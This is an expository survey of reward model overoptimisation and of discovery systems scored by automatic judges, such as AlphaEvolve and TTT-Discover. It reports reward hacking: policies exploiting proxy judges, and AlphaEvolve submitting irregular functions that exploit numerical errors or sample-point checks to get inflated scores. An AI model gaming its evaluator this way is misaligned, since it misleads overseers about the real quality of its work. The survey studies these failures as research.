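A reward model gives a score rather than a pass or fail, so selection can keep raising the score long after the answers have stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised language models against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

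At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues expressed the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how fast true quality improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and falls only to 1.16 at 60,000 samples. The decline is slow because best-of-n moves away from the initial model no faster than the logarithm of n. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that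 distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before quality fell. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger barely changed the location of the peak or the gap between the two scores.

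Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, but its gold score peaked somewhat higher. A penalty for moving away from the initial model did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues also considered why quality falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy's score were true quality plus random noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the score would be real and true quality would never fall. Such noise therefore can't explain the decline, which they think comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after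 extra length stops improving answers.

The experiment treats the gold model as infallible, so it measures how far one reward model departs from another and leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want.

### What later experiments changed

Quality also rises and then falls under direct alignment methods, which train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without first fitting a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for that exact formula.

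Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the highest gold score each could reach with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. That peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

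This growth is very slow. Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified setting:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to the prompt. If every answer is relevant, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The amount of optimisation worth doing grows with the logarithm of M, so doubling M makes only about 0.7 nats more divergence worthwhile.

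The measurements don't settle the exact formula. With the smallest proxy, a logarithm fits almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, and slightly better when the comparisons contain noise. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, so they haven't shown that actual training follows the same rule.

Watching for a fall in the gold score can also miss problems. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that robot policies optimised against visual reward models succeeded at their task more often, while one kind of failure also became more common. The simulator recorded both changes independently of the reward, but an average would have shown only the improvement.

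### Rare but large errors

A judge's average error is a poor predictor of how it performs under selection, because selection favours the answers that the judge overrates. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives a formula in which errors on the best answers matter far more than errors elsewhere. In its simulations, a proxy that was inaccurate only on the best answers looked acceptable under light optimisation, but its win rate collapsed as the KL divergence grew.

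In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask how bad this can get. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write the judge's score as true quality plus an error and classify error distributions by how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of an error falls at least exponentially as the error grows, while in a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly.

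Suppose the chance that a judge overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a million and average 2,000. If a model produces answers with such errors 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 20, while its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.08 nats. If it instead produces answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the average again rises by about 20, but the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. A model's average score can therefore be arbitrarily high while the model stays almost identical to the base model, even if the true quality of its answers doesn't improve.

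With a light tail, the same trick requires a large divergence from the original model. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), raising errors above 1,000 to 1% of answers requires a divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, the ideal penalised model reaches any level of true quality as the penalty weakens. They also prove versions of both results for selection that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold, which is closer to best-of-n.

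They then tested two reward models. For one, the scores of 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. A direct search for text with undeservedly high scores found only modest gains. If a language model produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by more than 13 nats and its average score by less than 0.03.

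This is reassuring about the extreme case, at least for these two models. It doesn't show that a KL penalty is enough, because the proof assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors won't be. Gao and colleagues' proxies declined without any evidence of a heavy tail. Limiting the score removes the extreme case. For example, a verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can't make an enormous error, but it can still accept wrong answers.

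### When best-of-n fails and what can replace it

Suppose a judge scores every answer correctly except one kind, which appears once in 10,000 samples and which it wrongly gives the top score. This judge is 99.99% accurate on ordinary samples. The chance that best-of-n draws at least one bad answer is 1% with 100 samples, 63% with 10,000, and almost 100% with 100,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off. They compare the expected quality of best-of-n's choice with that of an ideal model and show that, leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

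C/N + √(N × ε²)

Here N is the number of samples, and ε² is the judge's average squared error on the base model's answers. C measures coverage, and is larger if the base model rarely writes the answers that the ideal model would give. As N grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, but the second rises because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at N = 100, and the bound is 0.2. At N = 10,000, the first term is close to 0, but the second has grown to 1, which is the entire range if quality runs from 0 to 1.

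The best N depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know and which vary from prompt to prompt. Even with the best N, best-of-N can do worse than another algorithm using the same judge. It comes close to the optimum only if no answer is far more likely under the ideal model than under the base model.

Huang and colleagues propose a replacement called InferenceTimePessimism. It also draws N answers, but instead of always returning the one with the highest score, it chooses at random with weights of

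weight = (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative

The developer chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the average weight is 1. Suppose one answer in 100 scores 1.0 and the rest score 0.5. With β = 0.01, λ is 0.495, and the algorithm returns the top answer about half the time, whereas best-of-100 would always return it.

If scores run from 0 to 1, no answer's probability can rise by much more than a factor of 1/β, however many samples the developer draws. With β = 0.01, an overrated answer with a base probability of one in a million can't rise much above one in 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, the algorithm does as well as any algorithm can in the worst case, up to a constant factor, and that its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of samples grows. On GSM8K, with a reward model as the judge, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the new algorithm's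 accuracy rose and then leveled off.

The same limit applies to a correct answer with a base probability of one in a million. The algorithm uses only the judge's score, so it can't distinguish a brilliant, unusual answer from an overrated one. The limit that protects against error therefore also makes the algorithm pass over rare solutions.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes this preference explicit by subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers from the judge's score. In one example, the judge scored a long answer with many mathematical steps higher than 99.8% of the others, although it was wrong and ignored the required format. The penalty lowered its score because it was unfamiliar, and a direct, correct answer ranked above it. Tuyls and colleagues instead gave a bonus for unfamiliar answers, but they had a verifier to reject the wrong ones.

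### Why new answers are the hard case

A reward model learns from comparisons of answers that a language model has already written. An answer that the language model gives once in a million attempts would probably not appear among 100,000 comparisons, even if they all concerned the same prompt. It would probably be missing from the test set too, so the reward model could be completely wrong about it with little effect on measured accuracy.

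The theorem of Aouad and colleagues describes an extreme case of this. In their simplified setting, comparisons give no information about answers outside the compared set, so choosing such an answer gives no expected gain. Real reward models do generalise, since they can recognise a sound argument in unfamiliar words, but their training data can't establish how well they generalise to a new method.

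Judges can overrate or underrate unfamiliar answers. Overrating is easier to notice because selection favors overrated answers, so someone eventually reads them, whereas it discards underrated answers before anyone learns how good they were. Experiments with a gold model can also miss underrating if the gold model itself undervalues unusual answers. A better test would add correct but unusual solutions to a set of ordinary ones and check how the judge ranks them.

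The difficulty is smaller for judges that apply a rule, such as a proof checker, which checks a strange proof the same way as a familiar one. Unit tests fall in between, because programmers choose them to catch the mistakes they expect, and an unusual program may fail in a way they didn't expect.

### A preference for the familiar

Even a slight preference for familiar answers in the judge can have a large effect after training. Suppose a base model gives a conventional answer 80% of the time and an equally good but unusual one 20% of the time, and the judge scores them 1.0 and 0.9 respectively. Under the formula for ideal penalised training, the odds in favour of the conventional answer rise by a factor of exp(0.1/β). The unusual answer's share then falls from 20% to about 3% with β = 0.05, and to about 0.2% with β = 0.02.

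Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence of such a loss in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared models trained only to imitate example answers with models that were then also trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used for InstructGPT. RLHF helped the models handle unfamiliar prompts but made their answers to any one prompt much less varied.

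*NoveltyBench* (2025) tested 20 leading language models on prompts that have many good answers. The models' answers were less varied than those of human writers, and larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. But the study compared finished models, so it can't show how much of the loss of variety came from preference training.

A result from Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, at first seems to contradict this. They compared the base model OLMo-7B with a version that had been fine-tuned on example answers and then trained directly on preferences. Because OLMo's training data is public, they could measure originality as the share of short word sequences in an answer that never appeared in that data. GPT-4o rated the quality of the answers. The table gives averages over 250 prompts per task, with originality measured on five-token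 sequences.

| Task | Originality, base | Originality, trained | Quality, base | Quality, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a story | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Writing a line of poetry | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Using objects in unusual ways | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Originality and quality both rose on all three tasks. Raising the base model's sampling temperature made its answers more original but eventually much worse. Padmakumar and colleagues note that originality fell after RLHF in earlier work. They suggest the results may differ because that work compared answers with a large collection of internet text rather than the model's own training data.

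These results don't rule out a loss of variety, because Padmakumar and colleagues drew only one answer per prompt. Their originality measure corresponds to the weakest sense of "new", in which the text doesn't appear in the training data, so a model that wrote the same unpublished line of poetry every time would score perfectly. Best-of-n needs variety, since 100 copies of one answer give the judge nothing to choose between.

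The study also tests only one pair of models and doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of the fine-tuning before it. It uses a language model, GPT-4o, to judge quality, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.53 to 0.62). If GPT-4o shares the preference for familiar answers, its ratings would not reveal the problem.

### Updating the judge during training

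If a judge fails because the model has moved away from the answers it learned from, an obvious remedy is to collect verdicts on the new answers and retrain it. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve. They divided a training run that covers a distance d into k equal stages and assumed that a fresh judge at each stage works as well as the first one did. Adding up the stages gives

gold score = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

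Retraining therefore adds βd ln k. With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, a single judge yields a gold score of 4.2 and four successive judges yield 7.7. The benefit grows slowly with the number of judges. Retraining does not reduce ordinary noise in the scores, which the formula includes in α.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this procedure. They used a language model with 410 million parameters, much smaller reward models, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. In each round, the latest language model answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new judge and then continued with PPO.

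Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the judges came closer to the gold model. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Training each judge on all the comparisons collected so far gave by far the best results. Over four rounds, this means processing ten batches of comparisons instead of four, as well as collecting new verdicts each time.

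Wolf and colleagues found that language models often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, in which they had learned to exploit the judge, when training continued from the previous round with an updated judge. Restarting from the initial model in each round was more robust but limited how far training could go. It also discards any good solutions the model has learned, so each round has to find them again.

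New comparisons cover only the answers that the latest model gives. If it has stopped producing an unusual solution, the next judge will have no new data about that solution. Retraining the judge is therefore better suited to correcting overrated answers than underrated ones.

Other methods adapt the judge without rebuilding it from scratch. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to reward apologies. The paper compared eight answers that exploited a reward model with eight normal ones and found that they produced clearly different activations inside the language model. Its method therefore uses these activations to update the judge as the language model changes during training. *Chasing the Tail* starts from a rubric, a written list of criteria. A language model compares two answers, identifies what distinguishes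 them and adds this as a new criterion. The method focuses on high-scoring answers because errors in judging them do the most damage.

In *AdaptEvo* (2026), the AllSpark team tested a revised rubric on content moderation, in which a model decides which rule, if any, a post breaks. Four people reviewed each of the 3,395 training cases and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Ordinary GRPO rewarded agreement with one reviewer's label. The team's method relied less on the label where the evidence for it was weak, and more on a rubric for the model's reasoning. After one stage of training, the team replaced criteria that nearly every answer satisfied, since these no longer distinguished good answers from bad. It also had a stronger model write guidance based on recurring mistakes. The table shows how often each model chose exactly the right label.

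| Model | Cases from the training period | Later cases under changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| GRPO with fixed labels | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mixed reward with fixed rubric | 55.4% | 55.2% |
| Revised rubric, guidance and further training | 61.9% | 59.5% |

On the later cases, GRPO's accuracy fell as training continued, even though its reward kept rising, and it ended below the base model. The full method did much better, but the revised rubric accounts for only part of the improvement. On cases from the training period, giving the model the guidance after the first stage added 3.7 points. Further training with the new rubric then added 2.8, but the team didn't test how much the same training would have added with the old one. The experiment also included only one update, so it can't show whether a judge that keeps changing would stay ahead of the model it trains.

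## Discoveries made by systems with an automatic judge

Some systems that use a program as the judge have produced moves, constructions and proofs that experts accept as new, and Sutton counts several of these systems as capable of discovery. Their developers mostly wanted results and did not set out to measure what produced them. Usually, people choose the problem, a trained network proposes candidates, a search selects which to develop, and the judge scores them. The best evidence of how much selection contributes comes from comparisons that leave out one of these parts.

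### Games

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Many experts at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), a write-up of a talk by the DeepMind researcher Roberta Raileanu, describes it as a move no human would have played. But one of AlphaGo's networks, trained to predict human moves, had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000.

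AlphaGo chose move 37 by combining a network that imitated people with a search through possible continuations and a second network that estimated who would win. The imitating network gave the move a low probability, but 10,000 draws from that network would probably have included it. Winning the game doesn't prove that move 37 was the best one available, since the judge during play relied partly on a network's estimate.

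DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with random moves. It trained its network to predict the winners and the moves its search preferred, then used the updated network in the next games. It eventually beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. People supplied the rules, the search method and the design of the network, but no human games or other examples of good play. AlphaZero is therefore the clearest case of search and selection building an ability almost from nothing.

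Games make selection-based training unusually easy. When two beginners play each other, one of them often wins, so even random play produces successes to learn from. The opponent also improves at the same pace as the learner. A language model that fails every attempt at an open problem gets neither benefit.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) tested whether people could learn new ideas from AlphaZero. The researchers looked for concepts in its chess network that human games did not account for well, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then studied positions illustrating the concepts, together with AlphaZero's moves, and became better at solving such positions. The study was small, and answers counted as correct only if they agreed with AlphaZero, but it suggests that some of what AlphaZero learned was new to people and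 that they could understand it.

### Evolving programs

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) combined a language model with artificial evolution. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists FunSearch's large cap sets among the first results that language models helped to produce on open problems. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each axis, chosen so that no three lie on a line (including lines that wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. A program can confirm the result by checking every group of three points.

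FunSearch asked the language model for short programs that generate the points, rather than the points themselves. It kept the best programs as material for the next round. One reason to search this way, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), is that many elegant mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while countless messy objects that are nearly as good do not.

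AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs with stronger models. It gives the language model some of the better programs found so far and asks for modified versions, which an evaluator runs and scores. The programs and the best constructions they have found carry over from one round to the next, while the language model stays the same.

Each program is usually a search method that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of candidates that the model never wrote. One of AlphaEvolve's record constructions is a function with 50,000 steps, which the language model would be very unlikely to write out number by number. The model's effective support only has to include a program that can find those numbers.

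AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49 multiplications to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows when a program divides larger matrices into blocks and repeats the method, reaching about 10% for 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14.

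Theorists also study how fast the number of operations has to grow as matrices get larger. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a new bound on that growth. AlphaEvolve modified the researchers' existing optimisation program to get better results, so the new bound is partly due to the original program. The researchers then recalculated the bound in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

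AlphaEvolve also improved the lower bound on a kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The proven upper bound is 868. Georgiev and colleagues still listed 593 as the record in late 2025.

Other records did not last. One problem is to find how closely a function combined with itself can resemble a flat block. AlphaEvolve raised the best known bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962, two researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based optimisation, and a longer AlphaEvolve run reached 0.961. AlphaEvolve also found a bound of 0.3521 for an uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, but this was a record for only one formulation of the problem. Mathematicians using a different formulation had already reached 0.3283, and others have announced 0.3102.

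### Hints, failures and loose judges

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported both the failures and the successes. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known construction for most of the problems and improved on it for several.

One success concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general recipe for building small Kakeya sets in three dimensions. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that the recipe works, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. However, the recipe improved only the less important terms of the formula for the set's size. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was close to a published one. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper, although its language model may have seen it in training.

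Advice from people often made a large difference. On the related problem of Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best known construction in two dimensions until the researchers told it what size was possible. It then found several constructions of that size, though the hint included no method. On another problem, it beat the record only after the researchers supplied code for a classical construction. Georgiev and colleagues say that it always performed much better when the user was an expert on the problem. Deutsch's question about where the knowledge comes from therefore applies to many of these results.

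AlphaEvolve found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, but those conjectures may be true, so problems with known answers are a better test of its ability. For the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, where the best constant is about 1.568, AlphaEvolve reached 1.508 on its own and about 1.533 with hints. On other classical inequalities, it produced the optimal function within a few steps, apparently because the language model recognised the problem.

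In the first problem the team tried, the judge estimated integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve repeatedly proposed highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the estimate to get impossibly high scores. In other cases, it exploited judges that checked a condition only at sample points or relied on a cheap language model. Impossible scores were easy to spot, but a score inflated by a smaller error could be mistaken for a new record. For similar problems, the team later allowed only functions made of fixed steps, which leave less room for such errors.

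The researchers believed they knew exactly which values made a certain inequality about polynomials true, and used AlphaEvolve to confirm this. Its results suggested that the inequality held for more values. The researchers then realised that they had overlooked a condition in the problem and proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

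### How much evolution adds

Georgiev and colleagues tested different language models and amounts of parallel computation, but did not compare AlphaEvolve with a version without selection between rounds. In the original AlphaEvolve report, Novikov and colleagues (2025) did test a version without evolution on two tasks, and that version performed worse.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, made a broader comparison, testing two simple methods against ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They used ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same kind, because AlphaEvolve is not public. The first method sampled programs independently from a language model and kept the best. The second, sequential sampling, showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of their scores. Each method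 had a budget of $20 per problem. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
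| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Neither sampling method used scores to decide which programs to develop, so selection between rounds seems to have added little on these problems. The kissing number is an exception, since none of the $20 methods came near AlphaEvolve's result. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of the rankings could be due to chance.

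The simple methods still use selection, however. Many of the programs contain an optimisation routine that changes a construction slightly and keeps the changes that improve it. The researchers also use the judge to pick the best program at the end. The comparison is therefore much more informative about selection among programs than about selection within them.

How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, all three methods reached 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three improved to 0.3482. In another test, ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in one of three without them.

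With a 30-billion-parameter open model, *CodeEvolve* (2025) found a larger benefit from evolution than Gideoni and colleagues did. When packing 32 circles, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve. With 26 circles, a simpler form of evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full method. Part of the difference may be because Gideoni and colleagues used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro for simple sampling, and search probably helps a weaker model more.

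Other researchers have instead changed the generator or the information it receives. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compared searches, with and without a language model, for codes that protect information in quantum computers. Neither approach was clearly better overall. A conventional genetic algorithm, which uses no language model, scored 1,037 on a measure of how much information the codes could hold, compared with 704 for the search with a language model, and needed far fewer evaluations. But that measure doesn't include how well a code resists errors. On a measure that does, the search with a language model reached 12.0, while codes found by another genetic algorithm reached at most 4.0.

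*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) let the system search the scientific literature between rounds. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, evolution alone raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797, while evolution with literature research raised it to 0.815. Some apparent discoveries by such a system may be known ideas that it found and applied to a new problem.

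### Training on the problem itself

AlphaEvolve's language model doesn't learn from the search. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model while it worked on a single problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, made 50 updates to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with 512 attempts for each. This cost about $500 per problem.

Each attempt starts from an earlier solution. The method favours solutions with high scores but adds a bonus for those it has rarely built on. A solution it has never built on gets ten times the bonus of an equally ranked one it has built on nine times.

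The training also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which tries to raise the average score. A discovery needs only one excellent solution, so TTT-Discover gives each attempt a weight of

weight = exp(β × reward) ÷ average of exp(β × reward) over the group

and uses the weight minus 1 as the advantage, apart from a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Suppose four of eight attempts score 1.0, three score 2.0 and one scores 2.2. If training simply subtracts the average reward, the advantages are about −0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so it reinforces the good attempts almost as strongly as the best one. With β = 10, the advantages are about −1.0, −0.2 and 4.7, and training reinforces only the best attempt. The method adjusts β as it goes.

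Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the results with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training. The table includes a contest to write a fast program for a graphics processor, a scheduling contest, and a task to remove noise from measurements of gene activity.

| Task | Better if | Best human | Best other AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
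| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Graphics program (microseconds) | Lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Scheduling (millions of points) | Higher | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Removing noise (first test set) | Higher | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

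The Erdős problem asks how to divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a member of one set and a member of the other occurs too often. With the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different differences, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} give −2 twice. The bounds describe how small the largest count can be, relative to n, when n is very large. On this problem, independent sampling from the untrained model beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve, achieving about two-fifths of TTT-Discover's improvement over the human record.

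Sampling alone did much worse on the graphics and scheduling tasks, so reusing solutions and training on them must have mattered more there. On the noise-removal task, most of the improvement was possible without training. OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, reached 0.70 with the same unchanged model.

The clearest evidence about training comes from the graphics task, where the researchers tested the method with parts removed. The times below come from their own evaluator, so they differ slightly from the official contest result.

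| Training | Builds on earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover's objective | Yes | 1,203 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions reduced the time by more than half even without training. Training with the new objective then reduced it by another 42%, to below the best human time. Training on the average reward barely helped. Neither kind of training helped much without earlier solutions to build on. This is one of the few experiments to separate the effect of updating the model from that of keeping good candidates, but it covers only one task and appears to have used one run per version.

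Outside experts confirmed some of the results. A mathematician said anyone can check the new bounds by evaluating the functions. The organisers of the graphics contest said the winning strategy was similar to the best human solutions but better executed, and warned that its low-precision arithmetic could cause problems in full workloads. A biologist said better scores on the noise task might not lead to new biological insights. TTT-Discover did not improve on the second autocorrelation inequality or a second graphics task.

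In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models how to improve solutions in general. They had a teacher model with 397 billion parameters work on 371 tasks in OpenEvolve, then trained models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to imitate steps that had raised the score. When tested in OpenEvolve, all four trained models did better on average than their original versions.

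Filtering the training data with the judge seems to have helped. An 8-billion-parameter model's bound on the Erdős problem went from 0.4036 before training to 0.3812 after it imitated only the steps that improved the score. When it also imitated steps that didn't improve the score, its bound worsened to 0.4921. This comparison isolates the effect of filtering, but the solutions came from a much larger teacher model, so the student's improvement doesn't show that selection created anything new.

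Lee and colleagues also used their 8-billion-parameter model as a starting point for training on individual problems. On the Erdős problem it reached 0.380948, compared with 0.380956 for the original model. Both fell short of the best human result there, but both matched the best known packings of 26 and 32 circles. Circle packing has become a weak test of new methods, because *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) also matched the record for 26 circles with an 8-billion-parameter model after only about 200 attempts.

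### Proofs of open problems

TTT-Discover needs a score that can improve gradually, while a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof and doesn't check whether it is new. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions unknown to the mathematician who runs the list of problems, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Solving a problem from FrontierMath Erdős, a harder selection of Erdős problems that Epoch AI published in September 2026, would be stronger evidence that a model can produce novel solutions.

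On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says they cover 372 groups of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. Independent mathematicians have not confirmed the most prominent results.

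The automatic judge checked only some of OpenAI's results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some serious errors among the proofs without Lean versions.

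A Lean proof greatly reduces the risk of a logical error, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. They also need to understand the argument before they can build on it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

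These manuscripts provide almost no evidence about what selection contributed. OpenAI has not named the model or published its prompts, and it has published no comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning. It also hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve, which Sutherland has asked for. The ratio of 372 to 4,000, about 9%, isn't a success rate, because one group can cover several problems and OpenAI left out results it considered less significant.

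It is unclear who chose some of the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain very specific questions, and suggested that the model had generated them itself. When *Scientific American* asked about this, OpenAI did not answer. If the model did generate them, it did more than search for answers to problems people had set, though someone or something still had to decide which questions were worth pursuing.

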